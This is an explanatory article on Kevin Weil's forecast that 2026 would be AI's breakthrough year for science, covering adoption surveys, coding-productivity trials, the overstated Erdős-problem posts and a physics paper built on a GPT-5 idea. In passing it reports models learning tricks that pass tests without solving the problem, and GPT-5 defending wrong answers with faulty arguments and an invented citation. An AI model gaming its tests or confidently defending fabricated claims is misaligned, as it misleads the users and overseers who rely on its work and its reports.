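# Kevin Weil's prediction that 2026 would be AI's breakthrough year for science

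## What did Kevin Weil predict, and how can the prediction be checked?

Kevin Weil is an American technology executive who led OpenAI for Science from autumn 2025 until April 2026. The team, part of the company behind ChatGPT, aimed to make scientists more productive. In an interview that *MIT Technology Review* published on 26 January 2026, Weil told Will Douglas Heaven, "I think 2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering." During 2025, using AI to write code had gone from a habit of enthusiasts to ordinary practice among programmers. Weil expected the same change among scientists within a year.

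Weil was referring to language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text until they can continue any text plausibly, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. When he spoke, OpenAI's current model was GPT-5.2, which it had released in December 2025. GPT-5.2 is a reasoning model, which means OpenAI trained it to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Working longer takes more computation but tends to give better answers, so OpenAI offers "Thinking" and "Pro" settings that use more computation per answer. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as code, search or a proof checker.

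A language model can produce a false statement, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist, in the same assured style as a true one, which researchers call a hallucination. The equivalent in mathematics is a proof that looks right but has a gap. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) describes one remedy, Lean, a program that checks a proof step by step once someone has written it in a formal language. Lean can establish that the proof is sound, but not that the formal statement matches the question the mathematician meant to ask.

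Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. Weil's own example was GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, the older GPT-4 scored 39% on it, human experts about 70% and GPT-5.2 92%. But the answers to these questions are already known, unlike those in research. That is one reason for the interest in Erdős problems, the more than a thousand questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) that Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Many of them were still open at the start of 2026. Good mathematicians had tried and failed to solve some of these, while others had received hardly any attention, so the significance of a model solving one varies widely.

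### Weil and his team

Weil studied physics and mathematics at Harvard and began a PhD in theoretical particle physics at Stanford, but left with a master's degree. In March 2026 he explained on a podcast, Accelerate Science Now's *EP 15* (2026), that particle theorists may wait decades for a collider to test their ideas, and that he feared working for 40 years without changing anything. He went into software, which reached people sooner, and became senior vice president of product at Twitter and vice president of product at Instagram. He also co-founded the Libra cryptocurrency at Facebook and was a president at the satellite company Planet Labs. At OpenAI he was chief product officer before he moved to science. He therefore had some scientific training and a great deal of experience in getting people to adopt products when he took the job. He said on the podcast that he was "not even a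 physicist", and that the team was hiring working mathematicians, physicists and biologists because they could get things out of the models that he could not.

Weil (2025) announced the team on X on 2 September, calling its goal "the next great scientific instrument". OpenAI started later than its rival Google DeepMind, which had had a science team for years and had built AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two DeepMind researchers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. AlphaFold does one job, while OpenAI proposed to offer scientists a general model they could talk to about anything.

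Weil explained the timing in the OpenAI podcast episode *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead* (2025). He said GPT-5 had begun to prove new things that people could have found but had not, and he called these results "small breakthroughs". He took them as a sign of what was coming because at OpenAI he had often seen a task go from impossible for a model to barely possible, and then within six or twelve months to something people would not do without AI.

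### The wording of the prediction

Weil explained the comparison with software to *MIT Technology Review*. He said that programmers who used AI to write code at the start of 2025 were early adopters, and that twelve months later programmers who didn't use it were falling behind. He predicted that in another year, scientists who weren't using AI heavily would be missing a chance to "increase the quality and pace of your thinking". This is a little milder than his claim about programmers, since falling behind implies that colleagues who use the tools are visibly getting ahead.

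He repeated the forecast several times that week, when OpenAI was launching Prism, its web application for writing scientific papers. He made the comparison on Prism's press call and again on LinkedIn, where, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes Prism for AI-Fueled Scientific Research*, he wrote that 2026 would be "for AI in science what 2025 was for AI in software engineering". On the podcast Latent Space's *Prism* (2026), he said the year was "going to look a lot like what 2025 looked like for software", dropping the milder phrasing, and that he expected "that same kind of progression". He said that better models had contributed to the speed-up in software, but that much of it had come when companies built the models into the programs engineers already used, and that Prism was an attempt to do this for scientists.

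The prediction predated the interview and was OpenAI's official position as well as Weil's opinion. On 18 December 2025, OpenAI's head of US and Canada policy told the White House science office that the company saw 2026 as "the Year of AI and Science", and made the same comparison with software (Park, 2025, *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI*). The same day, OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of Energy to explore joint work, and Weil attended a White House event for the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for AI in science. *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (OpenAI, 2025), which announced the agreement, tied the "Year of Science" to an argument that scientists need computing power, real laboratories and access to frontier models, which OpenAI sells. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it was also a sales message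 and a lobbying position, and the company had an interest in people believing it.

The versions of the prediction differ in strength. Park wrote of AI "unlocking breakthroughs in scientific discovery", which goes further than Weil did in January. OpenAI was more cautious in *Introducing Prism* (2026). It expected "a comparable shift in science", and expected AI to speed up discovery partly by removing friction from daily work. Helping a scientist format equations faster would count towards the Prism version but hardly towards Park's.

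Weil gave his largest number at Cisco's AI Summit on 3 February 2026, where he spoke of doing "the next 25 years of science in the next five years", so that the world would have the science of 2050 in 2030 (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*). This is best read as an aspiration, because he put it as an "if" and had described it in November as the team's mission. It implies an average pace five times the normal one until 2030, but the pace could start low and rise, so no result from 2026 alone could confirm it or rule it out.

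On Latent Space, Weil's main argument that one year would be enough was the rule of thumb that once models score 5 or 10% on a test, they soon score 60, 70 or 80%. AI could already help with some parts of frontier research, so he thought science was at the start of a similar rise. The rule has some merit, and the GPQA scores fit it. But it rests on one executive's memory of about two years at one company, and the tests easiest to remember are those on which models later succeeded. Rising scores are also weak evidence that a biologist will change how she works or that her experiments will finish sooner.

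### What he did not predict

Weil did not forecast a great discovery by AI in 2026. Three months before the interview he had deleted a post that overstated what GPT-5 had done in mathematics, and in January he was more careful. Asked about game-changing discoveries, he said, "I don't think models are there yet." He was optimistic, but said the mission did not require such discoveries because science could speed up without an "Einstein-level reimagining of an entire field". OpenAI made a similar distinction in its January report on AI in science, crediting GPT-5.2 with combining known methods but saying that current models could not invent an entirely new kind of mathematics, as Newton did with calculus.

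On Latent Space, Weil spoke of "scientists plus AI together being better than scientists alone or AI alone", and he did not predict that AI would replace scientists. OpenAI had a separate goal of automating AI research, with a system at the level of an intern by September 2026. Weil described that effort as parallel to his own. Whether it succeeded or failed would not settle what he said about physicists and biologists.

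### Three claims to check

The comparison with software combines claims about uptake, speed and ability, and one could prove true while another proves false. For instance, every scientist might use a model daily without research going any faster, or models might solve famous problems while most laboratories carried on as before.

The uptake claim is that heavy use of AI will be normal among scientists by about January 2027. Surveys could confirm it if they sample working scientists at random across fields and measure how often they use AI and for what. The share who have ever tried a chatbot would not be enough, since Weil said "heavily". The claim would fail if most scientists still used AI only occasionally or mainly to polish their English, or if heavy use were limited to a few computational fields.

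OpenAI's own figures give a rough starting point. In January 2026 it counted about 1.3 million people a week using ChatGPT for advanced topics in science and mathematics, who sent nearly 8.4 million messages on those topics. The company also cited a UNESCO estimate that about 0.1% of the world's population are scientists, which comes to some 8 million people. Even if all of those users had been scientists, they would have made up only around one in six of the world's scientists, and the count includes students and engineers. Each user sent an average of between six and seven such messages a week, which is hard to call heavy use. The figures leave out other companies' models and simpler questions that scientists asked ChatGPT, so true uptake may have been a good deal higher.

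The speed claim is that scientists who use models get more done, and faster, than scientists who don't. It is the hardest of the three claims to test, and I think the most important.

It is also the one that Weil's word "acceleration" depends on. The best evidence would come from trials that randomly assign comparable research tasks to people with and without AI and measure the time until a result has passed its checks. Engadget's *OpenAI releases Prism, a Claude Code-like app for scientific research* reports that when reporters asked about invented citations at the Prism demonstration, Weil answered that scientists remained responsible for verifying their references. The hours they spend on this belong in the total. Scientists' own estimates of time saved are weaker evidence, and a rise in the number of papers is weaker still, because a model can make papers easier to write without making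 the findings better.

Speeding up one part of research speeds up the whole project by a smaller factor. Suppose that reading, calculating and writing take 40% of a project and experiments take the other 60%. If AI makes the first part five times as fast and the experiments take as long as before, the project takes 8% + 60% = 68% of its former time, which is a speed-up of about 1.5 times. The whole project can't go five times as fast while experiments alone take more than a fifth of its original time. Weil anticipated this problem. He told Latent Space that as AI began to work, the bottleneck would shift to the laboratory, and that robots would have to run experiments in parallel overnight.

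Some effects will take years to show. OpenAI says a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to go from target to approval in the United States, so research could speed up in 2026 without affecting which medicines are available that year. Good trials that found no gain once checking was included could count against the speed claim sooner, as could evidence that time saved on desk work only lengthened the queue for the laboratory. OpenAI's *Speeding Up Science* proposes that governments track inputs, uptake and outputs to see where science is accelerating. Separating the three is sensible because only outputs bear directly on speed.

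The ability claim is that the early signs of research ability, Weil's small breakthroughs, will become more numerous and more important. Evidence for it would be solutions, in several fields, to problems that specialists had seriously tried and failed to solve. These solutions would have to involve less human steering than before, and Lean or experts who had no part in the work would have to confirm them. The claim would fail if the new results kept turning up in old papers, or if they were limited to questions that nobody had worked on. Alongside the interview, The Decoder reported a baseline from the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that only about 1 or 2% of open problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the day to solve with minimal human help.

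How often a model solves a problem matters as well as whether it can. On OpenAI's podcast, Weil gave the example of a problem that a model solves in 5% of attempts. A scientist who tries three times has about a 14% chance of seeing a correct answer (1 − 0.95³), and needs 14 attempts for a better than even chance. Most people would give up well before then and conclude that the problem was too hard for the model. Even a scientist who kept trying would have to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. A laboratory that can run thousands of attempts and check them automatically may therefore announce a solution that an ordinary user of the same model would be unlikely to get.

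Tests that resemble whole research projects offer another way to check the prediction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best agents score below 20% on tasks that require replicating an entire scientific paper. By Weil's rule of thumb, a score in that range should rise steeply within about a year. If it didn't rise, that would be evidence against both the rule and the forecast he based on it.

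## What happened to software engineering in 2025?

Weil predicted that 2026 would be for science what 2025 was for software engineering, so how much he was predicting depends on what changed for programmers in 2025. Using AI became normal that year. The evidence that it made programmers faster is much weaker, and the most careful trial of the year found that it slowed them down.

### From suggesting lines to doing whole tasks

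GitHub Copilot, the first popular AI coding tool, worked like autocomplete on a phone. A programmer began a line, the tool suggested the rest, and the programmer accepted or ignored it. DORA (2025), a Google research programme on how teams build software, dates Copilot to mid-2022 and ChatGPT to November of that year. ChatGPT could write a whole function from a description, but the programmer still had to copy the code across, run it and paste any error messages back.

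Agents took over that last part. The start-up Cognition released one called Devin in 2024, according to the investor Joe Lonsdale. OpenAI's rival Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex that spring. Given a bug report, an agent searches the project for the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again.

AI coding agents produced uneven results for much of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year. They could often fix the core of a problem in a large project, but they typically left out documentation and important tests or broke the project's style rules. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, puts the "inflection point" in November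 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models (*Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, 2026). Weil gave his interview about two months later.

### Using AI, and having it write the code

ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, collected 49,009 survey responses between 29 May and 23 June 2025. Of the 26,004 professional developers who answered the question on AI use in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 51% used AI tools daily, another 17% used them weekly, and 15% neither used them nor planned to. Our World in Data cautions that this is not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, because programmers who now take all their questions to a chatbot may have stopped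 visiting.

*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) gives higher figures. Of the nearly 5,000 technology professionals surveyed, 90% used AI at work, and the median user had spent two hours with it on their most recent working day. The difference is partly due to the survey questions, since DORA's 90% includes people who used AI only occasionally. Both surveys show that AI was an ordinary tool for programmers by mid-2025.

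Weil's remark about programmers falling behind went further than this, since on Latent Space he spoke of using AI "to write a lot of your code". In Stack Overflow's survey, only about 1,900 people said they wrote code mostly with AI, around 6% of the 33,662 who answered the main question on AI use. Some 12,400 said they did it partly with AI. The published figure of 16.9% is a share of the 11,202 people who reported doing something mostly with AI. Agents were less common than chatbots. In Stack Overflow's survey, 14% of respondents used agents at work daily, and 61% of DORA's respondents never let AI work unsupervised in the background.

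Both surveys predate November, so they don't show how things stood at the end of the year. In February 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, put Claude Code's share of commits (saved changes to a project) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, at about 4%. The figure leaves out other agents and any code that people pasted in from a chatbot, so AI's full share was higher. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told Platformer in 2026 that he had not written a line of code himself for more than six months, but he leads the product and shouldn't be taken as typical. By early 2026 AI wrote most of the code for some programmers, but nothing in the surveys suggests that this was true across the profession.

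### The evidence on speed

Early experiments suggested that AI made software engineers faster. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time they spent on it by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. Other studies counted lines of code or finished changes and found increases of 14 to 51%. Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can rise without more work getting done, because AI may write wordier code or lead people to split one change into several.

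Their own trial avoided this problem. Between February and June 2025, METR paid 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed the tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

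The developers expected AI to cut the time their work took by 24%, but AI increased it by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut the time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output, which may be where the extra time went. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, so the AI had less to add. The projects were large (1.1 million lines on average) and full of unwritten conventions that the models missed. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against extending the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save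 a lot of time. The sample was also small, at sixteen people. METR (2025) considered it a more reliable finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. That finding also applies to scientists, whose own estimates make up much of the evidence on time saved in research.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without it. A reanalysis by a blogger who signs as TFD (2026),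 *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6% gain overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, but no reanalysis can include the tasks that developers never submitted. Their reluctance shows that they valued the tools, but not necessarily that the tools saved them time, since the first trial had shown that people can like working with AI even when it slows them down.

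Programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are far higher than anything in the trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some tasks so quick that people do work they would otherwise have skipped. METR's example is a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

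Studies of whole teams and products help to explain why large gains for individual developers might not lead to similar gains overall. According to the vendor Larridin, Microsoft researchers who followed the company's early-2026 rollout of coding agents found a 24% rise in merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted). But someone has to review those changes. *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of the research, reports that individual gains persisted into May 2026, while review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than the gains. It cites data from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers.

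Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used public GitHub records and internal Microsoft data to trace AI's productivity gains from writing code to releasing software. The gains were large for writing code and much smaller for releases. Across four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. A value so far below 1 means that adding more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

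A simple version of the standard formula shows how tight that limit is. If AI's contribution A and human effort H have equal weight, output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). When A and H are both 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output to about 1.21, and an unlimited A raises it only to 1.26, because people still have to review the code, test it and decide what to release. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, and the study's own model has more stages.

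By early 2026, agents were probably helping many programmers write code faster, with a much smaller effect on the software that reached users. Weil's remark about falling behind may well have been true of some programmers in January, but the best trial available to him was evidence against it.

### Why code suited AI

Programmers can find out quickly whether code works. A project's tests are small programs that run parts of the main one and compare the results with the right answers, often within seconds, so an agent can fail many times and still finish in a few hours. Mistakes are also easy to undo, because programmers keep every earlier version and can restore one with a single command. Even after a faulty release, 57% of DORA's respondents generally had the service working again within a day. The whole job also already takes place on a computer, where an agent can read and change everything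 it needs.

The same tests help to train the models. In reinforcement learning, a company gives the model a programming problem, lets it make many attempts, runs the tests on each one and adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. Companies can do this at enormous scale because no person has to grade the answers. But a model can learn tricks that pass the tests without solving the problem, and the Claude 3.7 agents show that even working code may be unfit to merge.

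Scientific work meets these conditions to very different degrees. The times below are typical ones.

| Work | Time to a verdict | Cost of a mistake | Automatic reward in training | Already digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Seconds to minutes | Low | Yes, from tests | Yes |
| Mathematical proof | Seconds to minutes in Lean, often months by human review | Low | Yes, if in Lean | Yes |
| Data analysis | Seconds to hours to run, much longer to confirm | Low until someone acts on it | Only where the answer is known | Mostly |
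| Laboratory experiment | Days to months | Materials, samples and time | Rarely | No |
| Clinical trial | Usually years | Possible harm to patients | No | Records only |

Proofs come closest to code, because Lean can check them automatically and a failed attempt wastes only computation. Checking a proof in Lean is arguably better than running a software test, because a proof covers every case rather than a selected few. But mathematicians write most of their work in ordinary language, so someone has to translate it into Lean first.

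A data analysis can run without an error and still give a wrong conclusion. For example, it might credit a drug with a benefit that came from its users being younger. Researchers can train a model on simulated data by planting a known effect and checking whether the model's method finds it. With real data, however, trying again until something passes, which makes an agent useful to a programmer, can produce false discoveries. If an agent runs 20 independent analyses on pure noise and accepts any result with a p-value below the usual 5% threshold, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

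Laboratory experiments are several orders of magnitude slower than software tests. An agent can run a 30-second test 960 times in an eight-hour day, while a biologist whose experiment takes a week gets 52 rounds in a year. Each round uses up materials, and a failure may mean the idea was wrong or only that a reagent had gone off. The robotic laboratories Weil hopes for would help by running experiments in parallel. A hundred week-long experiments at once would give a hundred results a week, but the next design would still have to wait for those results.

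Weil also suggested to Latent Space that in fields like nuclear fusion, where experiments are slow and expensive, a model could run many simulations first and save the real experiment for the end. This works to the extent that the simulation is accurate, and accuracy is more plausible for a well-understood physical system than for a living cell. One of the interviewers relayed the MIT chemist Heather Kulik's view that robots would greatly speed up work on some experimental problems and do little for others, and Weil called this reasonable.

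Clinical trials are the least like software engineering. Doctors who want to know whether a treatment improves five-year survival have to wait five years, and they can't return a patient to an earlier state as programmers can with code. AI may help choose the drug, design the trial and handle the paperwork, but this doesn't shorten the follow-up.

### What science would have to match

Going by the surveys, a year like the one software engineering had in 2025 would mean about half of working scientists using AI every day, typically for an hour or two, and perhaps one in seven using agents daily. Scientists would need AI inside the programs they already use, as programmers had it in their editors. By the end of the year, agents would need to be good enough for some scientists to hand over whole tasks, such as analysing a dataset and checking the result.

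Science could match software's 2025 record on speed with only widespread enthusiasm, modest or disputed time savings in trials, and little change in finished work. Weil was promising more than that when he spoke of accelerating science. Mathematics and the computational fields have the best chance of achieving this, because they share most of the conditions that helped programmers. Laboratory and clinical research would also need faster ways to get results from the physical world.

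## Why did Weil call the model a sparring partner and not an oracle?

In the post he deleted three months before the interview, Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved mathematical problems. In fact, it had found papers in which other people had already solved them. By January he was arguing that a model can help scientists even if most of its ideas are wrong. This is true where they can check an idea easily and reliably, but a physics paper built on a GPT-5 idea shows that even experts can miss a mistake.

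### The posts of October 2025

The episode began with an accurate post on X. According to eWeek's *GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck wrote on 12 October that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Bubeck himself put "solved" in quotation marks. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then reported solutions to ten problems that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open and significant partial progress on eleven others.

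Weil changed the meaning of this when he passed it on. He wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more, and that all 21 had been open for decades. Finding a solution can mean working it out or looking it up, but an unsolved problem has no solution to look up, so readers took Weil to mean that GPT-5 had worked out the solutions itself.

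Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally didn't know of a paper with a solution (Nusca, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, 2025). He added that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was impressive enough without exaggeration. OpenAI's rivals were harsher. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote "this is embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards" (TechCrunch, *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*, 2025).

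Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's post, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*. Bubeck had also used the phrase "found solutions" in a later post, although, as The Decoder pointed out, he knew what GPT-5 had done. He deleted that post too and apologised, saying that the model had only found solutions in the literature, which he still thought valuable because such searches are hard. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, did not believe Bubeck's claim that people had misunderstood him. Weil's explanation is easier to accept, but GPT-5's answers were correct, and he could have discovered his mistake by opening any of the ten references.

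People remembered Weil's post for a long time. In May 2026, an OpenAI model did disprove a conjecture that Erdős had posed in 1946, and Bloom helped check the result, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof*. TechCrunch's report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, still mentioned the post near the top.

### What GPT-5 had done

Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, described the search in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025). Weil was one of the paper's fourteen authors. Erdős and a colleague had posed problem 339 in a 100-page paper full of other problems. About 700 later works cite that paper. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on its first attempt when given a screenshot of the problem's web page.

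Sawhney and Sellke then asked GPT-5 about every problem the site listed as open, largely through automated queries, and had it filter the responses. They found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more, one fewer than in the October posts. The site still listed 685 problems as open at the end of that month, so roughly one search in seventy had turned up a full solution. This low rate hardly mattered, because the computer did the searching and the mathematicians read only the promising results. They found no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. Sawhney and Sellke also settled problem 848 by combining a new idea from GPT-5 with suggestions from three online commenters.

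Problem 1043 shows how mathematicians can lose track of a solution. It concerns the region of the complex plane where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1, such as z³ − 2z + 5, has size at most 1. In 1958 Erdős and two co-authors asked whether every such region casts a shadow of length at most 2 on some straight line. Pommerenke showed that the answer is no by constructing a region whose shadow is longer than 2.386 on every line. But he published this in 1961 as a short remark between two theorems, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German. Even the reviewer for the main database of mathematical papers overlooked the remark. GPT-5 found it, then translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

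A keyword search would probably have missed some of the other solutions. The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, and it proves a more general result in different terms. GPT-5 recognised that the result covered the problem.

Finding such papers saves work. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students before discovering that someone had solved it in a paper vaguely titled "On a problem of P. Erdős". Failed searches are useful too. Bloom and Terence Tao began recording problems for which models couldn't find a published solution, which gives people some assurance that they aren't repeating old work.

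A model can also do the opposite and reproduce a known proof without giving its source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. It first defended a wrong answer with faulty arguments and an invented discussion on a question-and-answer site. When they challenged it, it produced a correct and elegant proof of half the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They were excited to have a new theorem until they learned that Noga Alon had published it nearly three years earlier, with the same proof as GPT-5's. A fresh query to GPT-5 Pro then found Alon's paper. Unlike Weil, they had no list of references at hand that would have corrected the mistake.

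### Weil's argument in January

In the *MIT Technology Review* interview, Weil argued that if models can gather what people already know, including forgotten solutions, scientists will waste less time on problems that someone has already solved. He said this speeds up science even without new discoveries. The Erdős search is good evidence for this in mathematics.

Weil's other argument was that wrong suggestions can help researchers develop ideas. A former mathematics professor on his team had described being wrong 90% of the time when discussing research with a colleague, and said this was the point of the conversation. One person suggests something that doesn't work, the other sees how to fix it, and together they find a way forward. Weil wanted scientists to treat GPT-5 as that kind of partner, not as an oracle whose answers they accept. OpenAI was also trying to make the model present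 its ideas less confidently.

Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, describes something similar in his contribution to OpenAI's paper. No model had yet made a decisive contribution to his research, but a bad suggestion from one sometimes made him think "That clearly doesn't work ... but wait a minute!" and led him to a better idea. GPT-5 also solved small, well-defined problems for him in seconds and showed him why some of his plans couldn't work. But when he gave it a vaguer idea, it tended to produce an argument that the idea worked, with details that turned out to be wrong when he read them closely.

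Weil's comparison with a colleague is weakest here. A good colleague who is wrong 90% of the time usually says which ideas are guesses, and drops a bad one when someone finds the flaw. Bubeck and colleagues warn that GPT-5 can make mistakes confidently and defend them "ardently". So the scientist has to do more checking than she would with a person, and whether the partnership is worthwhile depends on how much work that checking takes.

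### When an unreliable partner is worth having

Suppose that one in ten of a model's suggestions is right, that checking a suggestion takes ten minutes, and that a right one saves five hours. Ten suggestions would then take 100 minutes to check and save 300 minutes on average. The time saved would match the time spent checking even if only one suggestion in thirty were right, so under these assumptions a sparring partner could be wrong more than 90% of the time and still be useful.

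If checking instead takes a two-week experiment, testing ten suggestions one after another takes 20 weeks, and the one that works still saves only five hours. Even a model that was always right would not be worth consulting. But a good idea in a laboratory can save much more. If it saved the team six months of work, 20 weeks of testing would be just about worthwhile.

But a laboratory usually has its own ideas to test. If one in five of those works, the laboratory needs five experiments on average for a success, compared with ten using the model's suggestions. Testing the model's suggestions would then slow the laboratory down unless the successes were worth more or the scientists could reject most of the bad suggestions before running an experiment.

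Most of the scientists who praised GPT-5 in the interview could easily check its answers. Robert Scherrer, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, said that it had solved a problem he and a graduate student had been unable to solve for months, though it still made dumb mistakes. Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, valued it for finding connections to work he didn't know. In OpenAI's paper, he describes giving it a new theorem in geometry. After eight minutes, it pointed him to a paper from 2000 on optimisation, which seemed so unrelated that he could have mistaken the link for a hallucination. Working through the older proof confirmed the link, and he and his colleagues then extended their theorem using it. Even so, he told the magazine that he had seen very few new ideas from models that would merit publication on their own.

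Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory who said language models were already essential for scientists, gave an example from biology. GPT-5 Pro correctly predicted that briefly treating immune cells with a compound that blocks their use of sugar, while engineering them to attack cancer, would make them better at killing cancer cells. Unutmaz could check the prediction immediately because his laboratory had already done the experiment but not published it. A biologist without those results would have had to run the experiment. The model also proposed experiments to explain an older finding, and his team would still have to run them before publishing.

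All three scientists had contributed case studies to OpenAI's paper, so they were not independent of the company. Scherrer had also received access to GPT-5 Pro from Alex Lupsasca, a Vanderbilt colleague who had joined OpenAI. Andy Cooper, a chemist at the University of Liverpool with no connection to the company, was less enthusiastic. His group did not use language models to come up with ideas, though it was starting to find them useful for directing robots, and he had not found them fundamentally changing how people do science. His lack of ties to OpenAI may explain the difference, as may his field, where testing an idea means making a material.

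This assumes checking catches every wrong idea. Suppose instead that the ten-minute check catches 95% of them and never rejects a right one. Out of 100 suggestions, 10 are right and pass, and on average 4.5 of the 90 wrong ones pass too. Nearly a third of the ideas the scientist accepts are therefore wrong (4.5 out of 14.5). Before counting these errors, the 100 suggestions saved her a net total of about 33 hours, so if each error later wastes more than about seven and a half hours, she would have done better without the model.

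Consulting the model is worthwhile if pS > c + (1 − p)mL, where p is the chance that a suggestion is right, S is the time a right suggestion saves, c is the time a check takes, m is the share of wrong suggestions that pass the check, and L is the time lost to each wrong suggestion that passes. Weil's remark about being wrong 90% of the time is about p, but m and L can matter more in research because a mistake in a published paper can waste many people's time.

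### An error that passed peer review

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, took precautions against such errors. His *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* explains that he used GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, with one copy of a model proposing each step and another checking it. He compared working with AI to having a "brilliant but unreliable genius" as a colleague, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, and warned that even experts could miss its mistakes. The resulting paper, *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025), passed peer review at Physics Letters B. Hsu announced that its main idea came from GPT-5, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promoted it.

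Hsu wanted to know whether physicists could make quantum mechanics nonlinear without contradicting relativity. The standard theory is linear because its rule for how a system changes, called the Hamiltonian, does not depend on the system's current state, as it would in a nonlinear theory. Steven Weinberg proposed a nonlinear theory in 1989, and Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski soon showed that it would allow signals faster than light.

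GPT-5 suggested a test based on the fact that relativity has no universal "now". Physicists can divide spacetime into successive moments in many different ways, and the predictions have to be the same whichever they use. If two points x and y are so far apart that light cannot travel between them in the time available, moving the present forward slightly at x and then at y should give the same state as doing it at y first. In symbols, [δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)]|Ψ⟩ = 0, where |Ψ⟩ is the state, δ/δσ(x) is the effect of moving forward at x, and the square brackets mean the difference between the two orders.

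Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, found that this tests for the wrong property. He showed in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it detects theories that are nonlocal, in which what happens at one place depends directly on conditions somewhere else. It gives the same results whether or not the theory is linear:

| Type of theory | GPT-5's test | Compatible with relativity, according to Oppenheim |
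|---|---|---|
| Linear, local | Passes | Yes |
| Linear, nonlocal | Fails | No |
| Nonlinear, local (Weinberg's) | Passes | No |
| Nonlinear, nonlocal | Fails | No |

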